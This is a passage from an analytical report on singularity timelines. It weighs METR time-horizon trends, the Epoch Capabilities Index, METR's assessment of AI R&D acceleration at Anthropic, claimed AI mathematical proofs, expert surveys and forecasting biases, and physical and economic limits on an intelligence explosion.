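None of these is a date for a singularity. On an exponential curve, a task length of one working year is an arbitrary threshold, like Kurzweil's billion. An AI could complete a year-long programming project with a clear specification and still be unable to decide which project was worth doing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's graph as showing AGI within five years, when it contained little evidence about AGI.

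The extrapolation also assumes that the trend won't change. The dates in the table are too late if AI begins to speed up its own development substantially, and too early if companies can't keep expanding their computing power. So far, people have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the leading time horizon at the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The Decoder reports that she later considered 100 hours plausible.

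### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models now get nearly full marks on most tests within a year or two, which makes it hard to track progress with any one test for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many tests. Epoch AI can put easy old tests and hard new ones on the same scale because models from different years have taken some of the same tests.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in the time horizon, and a self-accelerating loop would make the line bend upwards.

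Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. By the rule of thumb, that is three doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every four months. This agrees with METR's trend, but it is not independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's data. Among models that the public can use, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate since April 2024 rather than continuing to accelerate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

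### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The public index leaves out unreleased models. The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined the company's data on computing power, staff and unreleased models.

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is visible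 only when the internal models are included. He notes that the redactions hide METR's strongest evidence, and that METR had not expected so much acceleration.

The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analytical choices gave speedups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and only 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to tests than other companies do. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam attributes much of the public acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which a company can do only once.

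It is harder to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible if the extra spending went to things other than training, such as experiments, data and staff.

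The 80% matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold of AI doubling the pace of its research progress. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's central figures put the company close to it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI provides 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4.

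Anthropic's August denial is weaker counter-evidence than it first appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. METR also said Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

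Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees put the speed-up from the latest model as high as twelvefold, but METR treated these as very weak evidence. An engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

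### How much research AI does

Companies also measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, extrapolated this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

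The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. A share also can't exceed 100%, so rapid growth from a low starting point must eventually slow. The last few percent may be the hardest to automate and may include choosing what to study. AI's role appears more modest in METR's interviews, where it mostly helps researchers instead of doing the research on its own.

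OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives the success rates of the company's agents on real internal research tasks.

| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
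|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a low success rate more than doubled in seven months. But success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a model's training to 35% on starting the training and 25% on writing the software that runs finished models.

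Naam uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's tests are badly wrong. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, whereas estimates derived from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

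The table above shows both the rapid progress and Naam's slow progress. We can assume that 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks and fit a curve like METR's to each month's figures.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Two points for each month are too few to determine the shape of the curve, and the 80% values lie well below the range of the data. But the calculation shows how the same agents can improve quickly at 50% success and barely at all at 80%. They became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. A researcher can delegate a difficult task to an undependable agent if success is easy to check. An AI that developed its successor without people would have to notice its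 own mistakes, so Naam's stricter measure is arguably more relevant to a singularity.

His comparison is less convincing as a forecast, because tasks inside a company are not a fixed test. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down even while AI was getting better. The figures also cover less than a year at one company. By contrast, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that measures of activity don't establish that science is moving faster.

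AI has done less well in independent tests of complete research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with another company's model produced a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but both failures fit Bradley's prediction that AI would acquire engineering skill before research taste.

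METR compared the cost-effectiveness of AI models and people at speeding up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour to make training 1% faster, and much of that went on ideas that failed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and that the project's maintainer found many of the AI's ideas unoriginal.

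In Anthropic's own test of a similar skill, Claude's average speed-up of some training code rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The results probably differ because Anthropic's test starts with plenty of known improvements left to make, whereas the volunteers had already used most of theirs. The frontier of AI research is more like the volunteers' project, so the 52-fold gain is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up frontier research.

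### Mathematical results in late 2026

In the last week of November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That week, Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about how hard certain polynomials are to compute. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) considers that week part of the singularity's beginning.

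Not all of these claims have the same support.

| Claim | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication needs fewer steps than anyone had proved (OpenAI, October) | Independent mathematicians wrote up the argument and extended it |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | Claimed, with a version for a proof-checking program |
| Proof of the conjecture about polynomials (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Claimed |
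| Six papers by a team of AI agents, all posted on one day (Google) | No outside expert had checked them |

Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treats the Riemann hypothesis as proved and reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes this check is very unlikely to contain a faulty step, but specialists still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. Until they do, the proof remains a claim, although a much stronger one than an unchecked manuscript.

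If the proof holds, it will undermine one argument for later dates. In May, Clark took the lack of striking machine insights as evidence against his own forecast, and solving such a famous mathematical problem would surely count as a striking insight, even with a human collaborator. It would be weaker evidence about self-improvement, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a choice of research direction may take months to show results.

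Bauschard argues that such results feed back into AI, and the matrix result is his best example, since AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications. The number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grows as a power of their width. OpenAI lowered the best proven exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, which by itself would mean about a third as many steps for matrices 10,000 numbers wide. But the exponent describes how the number of steps grows for extremely large matrices, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size that AI uses. So the proof doesn't make AI cheaper to train unless someone finds a practical method.

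### What a self-accelerating loop would look like

METR's estimate for Anthropic is compatible with two futures. AI may have given research a single large boost, after which progress is exponential again at about twice the old rate. Or each improvement may be making the next one come sooner, in which case the rate will keep rising.

A second and third increase in the rate of progress, without faster growth in computing power, spending or staff to explain it, would distinguish a self-sustaining loop from a single boost. If Anthropic's progress is still about twice the historical rate in October 2027, that would suggest a single boost. If it is four times the historical rate by then, and eight times a year later, the loop is probably sustaining itself. The increase would also have to appear in tasks that need judgement, because companies can train AI intensively on anything a computer can score.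 Even an observer with ideal information would need months to be confident of the difference.

Surveys are a poor guide to how much of each increase AI caused, even when OpenAI's researchers say they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months. A company could learn more by withholding its newest AI from some randomly chosen teams and comparing their progress with that of the others. Competing companies have a reason not to do this, because the teams without the AI would presumably fall behind.

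If AI progress stayed at twice its old rate from October 2026, even without further acceleration, it would reach by late 2035 what the old rate would have reached at the start of 2045. This assumes that the whole field sustains for nine years the pace estimated for one company on well-specified tasks. It also applies only to AI, not to the devices in people's brains that Kurzweil's singularity requires.

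## Surveys and forecasting panels

As a group, AI researchers who answer surveys give human-level AI roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2035. Estimates from other panels range from about one in eight to better than even. Few surveys cover the singularity itself, but the researchers' answers about what would follow human-level AI imply about a one-in-ten chance of explosive progress by 2035.

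### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted them, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

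Other respondents answered a similar-sounding question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time, yet the 50% dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the first group was told to assume no major disruption, and the second group had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties.

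If the chance of the event is the same every year, these dates imply a probability for 2035. The task forecast reaches 50% after 24 years, so the probability by 2035, after 12 years, is 1 − 0.5^(12/24), or 29%. The same method gives 9% for occupations. It also predicts that the task forecast passes 10% after a little under four years, which matches the published date of 2027.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its notice of the results, describes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. If the chance is again the same every year, these dates imply a chance by 2035 of about 35% for all tasks and 10% for all occupations. The responses predate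 the events of 2025 and 2026.

### Panels and prediction websites

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, panellists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

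The median expert put this at 80%. Assuming it happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both median years are conditional, like Marta's forecast of superintelligence. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in about 2057. The overall chance by 2035 is about 12% to 14%, depending on how one fills in the years before 2039.

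On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the dates are much earlier. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, one system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests and needs no robot, was August 2028.

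On 21 January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, estimated when AI would pass a difficult Turing test. In this test, the judges try hard to expose the AI, and its human rival is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. On average, the members gave a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023), which suggests about 40% by 2035. AIMultiple, a technology research company, dates the same figures to January 2026, which appears to be a mistake.

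The group's headline date of 2041 is the mean of eight individual medians, which run from 2034 to 2060. The middle of the eight is 2038, and two fall in 2034 or 2035. The group had also changed its mind quickly. In their last published forecast of this kind, its members had given only a 32% chance by late 2042.

Researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 expected AGI much sooner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of the 103 researchers polled thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll's definition of AGI was looser than the panel's, requiring only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

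| Who answered | When | Event | 50% date | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | About 29% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | About 9% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | About 35% |
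| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | About 10% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a difficult Turing test | 2041 | About 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 | About 12–14% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | More than 50% |
| Researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 2029–2031 | At least 66% of respondents expect it |

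The last row gives a share of respondents, whereas the others give probabilities. A researcher who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in 2030 may still give it a 40% chance of arriving after 2035, so 66% of respondents is not the same as a 66% chance.

Definitions explain part of the spread. Under the definition used by the institute's experts, AI must beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the experts must agree that it has. On Metaculus, a system can qualify by passing a fixed set of tests. But those tests also include a physical task, the model car, and the Metaculus median is still about 25 years earlier than the experts' unconditional median. The two groups therefore probably disagree about the pace of progress as well.

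### What respondents expect after human-level AI

Grace and colleagues asked random subsets of their respondents three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented an argument like Good's, that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents chose how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Most gave it at least about an even chance, and the median answer was in the 41–60% band, as in 2016 and 2022.

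For the other two questions, respondents assumed that machines could already do every task and estimated the chances of two further changes. The table shows their median answers from 2023 and what these would mean for 2035 and 2045.

| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied chance by 2035 | Implied chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% | 11% | 25% |
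| AI vastly better than people at all jobs | 10% | 60% | 6% | 16% |

The last two columns combine these medians with the 2047 forecast, using a smooth curve drawn through the answers for 2 and 30 years. The results are rough because they mix answers from different people and the medians hide disagreement. By this calculation, explosive progress reaches a 50% chance in the mid-2060s, nearly twenty years after machines are forecast to be able to do every task.

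*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a similar gap in a survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents saw a 50% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would arrive between about 2040 and 2050, and they expected superintelligence within another thirty years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, which is comparable to electricity, 24% to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Only level 10 sounds like Kurzweil's singularity, though agriculture changed human life so much that von Neumann might have counted level 9 as well.

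Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for global catastrophes, gave an earlier date in spring 2026. Its aggregate forecast for superintelligence ran from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens and, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Emerj, an AI research company, asked about the singularity by name in a poll of 32 researchers around 2019. About 45% expected it before 2060, 34% later, and 21% thought it would never happen. These date ranges are too broad to show how many expected it around 2035, and each respondent accounts for about three percentage points.

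AIMultiple lists this poll under the heading "When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?", along with surveys that asked only about AGI. The researchers whose dates fall in the 2040s were forecasting machines that can do every task, and the median respondent gave explosive progress only a 20% chance within two years of such machines arriving. Readers of the list could easily merge the two events and conclude that most AI researchers expect a singularity in the 2040s, almost two decades earlier than the researchers' answers imply.

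In the Cybernews poll, 26% of respondents thought AI could already recursively improve itself and 22% thought AGI existed, so some seem to share Kendiukhov's view that recursive self-improvement could begin before AGI. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, while 21% expected it in six to ten years, a period that includes 2035.

### Effects of wording and analysis

AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within certain numbers of years. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of this happening by 2035 is 39% with the first method and 22% with the second. AI Impacts gives the two methods equal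 weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

How survey answers are analysed can matter as much as how the questions are worded. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging the probabilities. If five researchers gave all-purpose AI a 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving by 2048, the average would be 36%, but the median would be 20%.

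Adamczewski prefers to combine the questions about tasks and occupations and look at the median respondent. On this analysis, the median expert in 2023 gave full automation only a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Because respondents disagreed so much, a single date such as 2047 is a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes.

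Respondents may also not have worked out their long-range dates in much detail. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. But the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations 48 years. If respondents had built their forecasts up from individual tasks, the overall dates should not have moved so much more than the dates for those tasks. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

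### Who takes part

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying participants and keeping its invitations vague about the subject, and it found no sign of a large bias. However, respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

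AI Impacts' survey results are probably also biased towards later dates. AI Impacts thinks it reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds participants. Including more of their staff would probably bring the dates forward, but would not necessarily make them more accurate, because these employees have commercial interests.

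People who choose to forecast AI may already find early dates plausible. Samotsvety acknowledged that its members might have joined the exercise because they considered AI important. Its good track record came mainly from questions about politics and technology that could be settled within a year. Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, contributed to Samotsvety's discussion or forecasts, so the two groups' dates are not fully independent.

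Superforecasters used to be much more sceptical. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. In 2026 their answers implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large change.

### The record of past predictions

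Early AI researchers often overestimated how quickly the field would progress. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Neither his forecast nor the one I. J. Good made that year came true.

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI, at least its performance on tests. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* covers a survey that asked people to predict AI's test scores at the end of 2025. The paper notes that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with a reported score of 24%.

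Time horizons also rose faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

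The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In 2023 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, that date was more than twenty years too late, although the question required AI to work without human help and Alpöge worked alongside Claude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of them said at least 81%, and another quarter said at most 30%.

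These errors are a good reason to expect the next few test scores sooner than the surveys suggest, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, because forecasters can underestimate how fast scores will rise while overestimating what high scores mean. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a high-quality machine-learning paper on its own by about 2042. In 2026, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' small trial still fell short of writing such a paper.

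### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Some people suspect that forecasters date the singularity just early enough to live to see it. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible when they were about seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau reported a similar pattern, and the writer Kevin Kelly named it the Maes–Garreau law.

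If the law is true, a forecaster's age should strongly affect the predicted date. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 could put the event up to fifty years away, while a 70-year-old would have to put it within ten. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared the dates with the forecasters' expected lifespans and found no cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths.

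"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" found that over a third of predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions did not differ much from other people's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that could still come true. This supports Charles Platt's complaint that the predicted date keeps receding.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had worked in the field for longer did not give significantly earlier or later dates for AI that can do every task. If the law were strong, older researchers should have expected that AI much sooner, though length of career is only a rough guide to age.

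Individual cases fit the law only loosely. Masayoshi Son has forecast superintelligence for 2035, when he will turn 78, but in 2017 he had named 2047, when he will turn 90. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so he will see that year only if he lives unusually long, as he hopes to. Altman will be 50 in 2035 and could expect to live to see a much later date.

The 15-to-25-year pattern is a more serious worry for surveys. The 2023 date of 2047 was 24 years away and the 2024 date of 2042 was 18 years away, both within the range that forecasters have always favoured. But the distance in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 or 38 in 2022, and then to 24 and 18. It would not have fallen like this if respondents had simply repeated a comfortable number of years. If the date in the next survey is 12 years away or less, it will be outside the usual range.

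## Physical, economic and political limits on speed

If superintelligence arrived in 2034, the economy would take time to transform. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought explosive progress would probably come more than two years after machines could do every task. The delay depends on how much of science and industry is thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, and how much is building, testing and waiting. People could also decide to slow AI down.

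### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse expect the step to be short. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year.
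2. The number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models.
3. AI will probably match the combined research effort of all people within two decades, and perhaps within one.
4. Growth will continue after that. Even if training runs stop getting larger and AI doesn't improve its own software in a loop, AI's research effort would still grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.
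5. A century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade.

A rough calculation shows where a number like 600 comes from. At 4% a year, human research effort grows about fiftyfold in a century, which compensates for discoveries getting harder to make. To make a century's discoveries in a decade, research also has to run ten times as fast at every stage. Multiplying the two gives a 500-fold increase, or somewhat more if researchers duplicate one another's work.

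MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and equipment. AI's research effort would have to grow only 2.5-fold a year to meet it, half their cautious estimate of fivefold, so their conclusion holds even with large errors in the growth rates.

The paper's conclusion is more vulnerable to an error in its allowance for experiments, which assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of them. The paper gives good reasons to think it often can. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiment, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. But if a question can only be answered by waiting for a result, adding more researchers doesn't help.

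They also reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. This is true of the total, but some forecasts depend on particular fields. Connecting human brains to the cloud, for example, requires medical advances that a decade might not bring if it produced a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only ten years' worth in medicine.

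### From software to factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" to follow. Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, so industry could keep doubling without more human workers. They think output could double every few years, or even every few months.

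The beginning would be slower. In March 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first good robots, perhaps with AI designing them and directing the work.

Robots also have to become cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same pattern and had to become ten times cheaper, the total number ever built would have to double about seven times. With one doubling a year from 2034, that would take until 2041.

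Energy and materials probably wouldn't stop this growth early. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so there is room for a hundredfold increase. But the amount of sunlight available doesn't determine how fast energy use would grow. A hundredfold increase takes under seven years if energy use doubles every year, and 33 years if it doubles every five.

### Experiments, construction, power and adoption

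Medicine is the clearest example of research that is hard to speed up. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to reach patients, and human trials account for much of that time. Superintelligence could find better drugs to test and run many trials at once, but directly testing whether a brain implant is safe for ten years would still take ten years. It might predict long-term effects from early measurements, but someone would first have to check that the predictions were right. This delay affects Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and AI much more than it affects superintelligence.

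Construction is slow for different reasons, and AI could probably do more about them. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites estimates that data centres may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, more than a fifth of a year's US output. In the third quarter of 2025, US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, investment doubles every four and a half years, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of possible AI researchers grows 25-fold in one year. Better designs and robots that work all night would shorten construction, but the robots would have to be built first.

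The supply of power and chips could delay superintelligence itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. Training runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year, and at that pace they would reach those limits in about six years, around 2031. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, progress will depend more on software. Software may have plenty of room to improve, because by one rough measure AI needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. A superintelligence could presumably find some of these savings, but for a forecast of 2034 to come true, developers would have to build the first one without that help.

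Adoption depends more on people than on physics. Clark told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI would become very good but enter the economy more slowly. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said that AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it. A superintelligence could ease adoption by redesigning a company's procedures, and new companies built around AI could replace slow ones. A superintelligence would have less influence over licensing rules, courts and customers who want to deal with a person.

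MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that human decisions will not speed up along with technology. They imagine the past century's technology arriving ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They use the example to argue that governments should prepare early. The example also suggests that governments unable to keep up might forbid some technologies until they have time to study them.

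### Nordhaus's tests

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that if technology accelerates as Kurzweil expects, the growth rate of income should also rise. Kurzweil did not turn this into a forecast of economic growth in his 2005 book, but the January 2001 version of his essay on accelerating returns included a quantitative theory of how technology raises growth. In that essay, he wrote that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as its speed limit.

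In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an economic singularity was approaching. In his analysis, whether one occurs depends mainly on whether information technology can replace other inputs to production. If it can, computing takes over more of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the things computers can't do limit growth, however cheap computing becomes.

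He tested whether computing was replacing other inputs. If it were, the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software) should receive a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Capital should also grow faster than output, and productivity and wages should accelerate. Both shares were rising, but most of the other signs were missing. Even if the favourable trends continued, a singularity would be about a century away.

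One of the favourable signs has strengthened since then. Spending on computers and software has grown rapidly, so information technology is probably still rising as a share of capital, and the IMF thinks US output would have been markedly weaker without AI. But building a data centre adds to output as soon as construction starts, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive, so the spending doesn't show that growth has become self-reinforcing.

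Nordhaus's tests are better at ruling out a slow approach to a singularity than a sudden one, because national accounts record only what AI has already done to production. If AI took over research in 2032 but didn't begin to change factories until 2035, most of the signs could still be missing in 2034.

### Epoch's review of explosive growth

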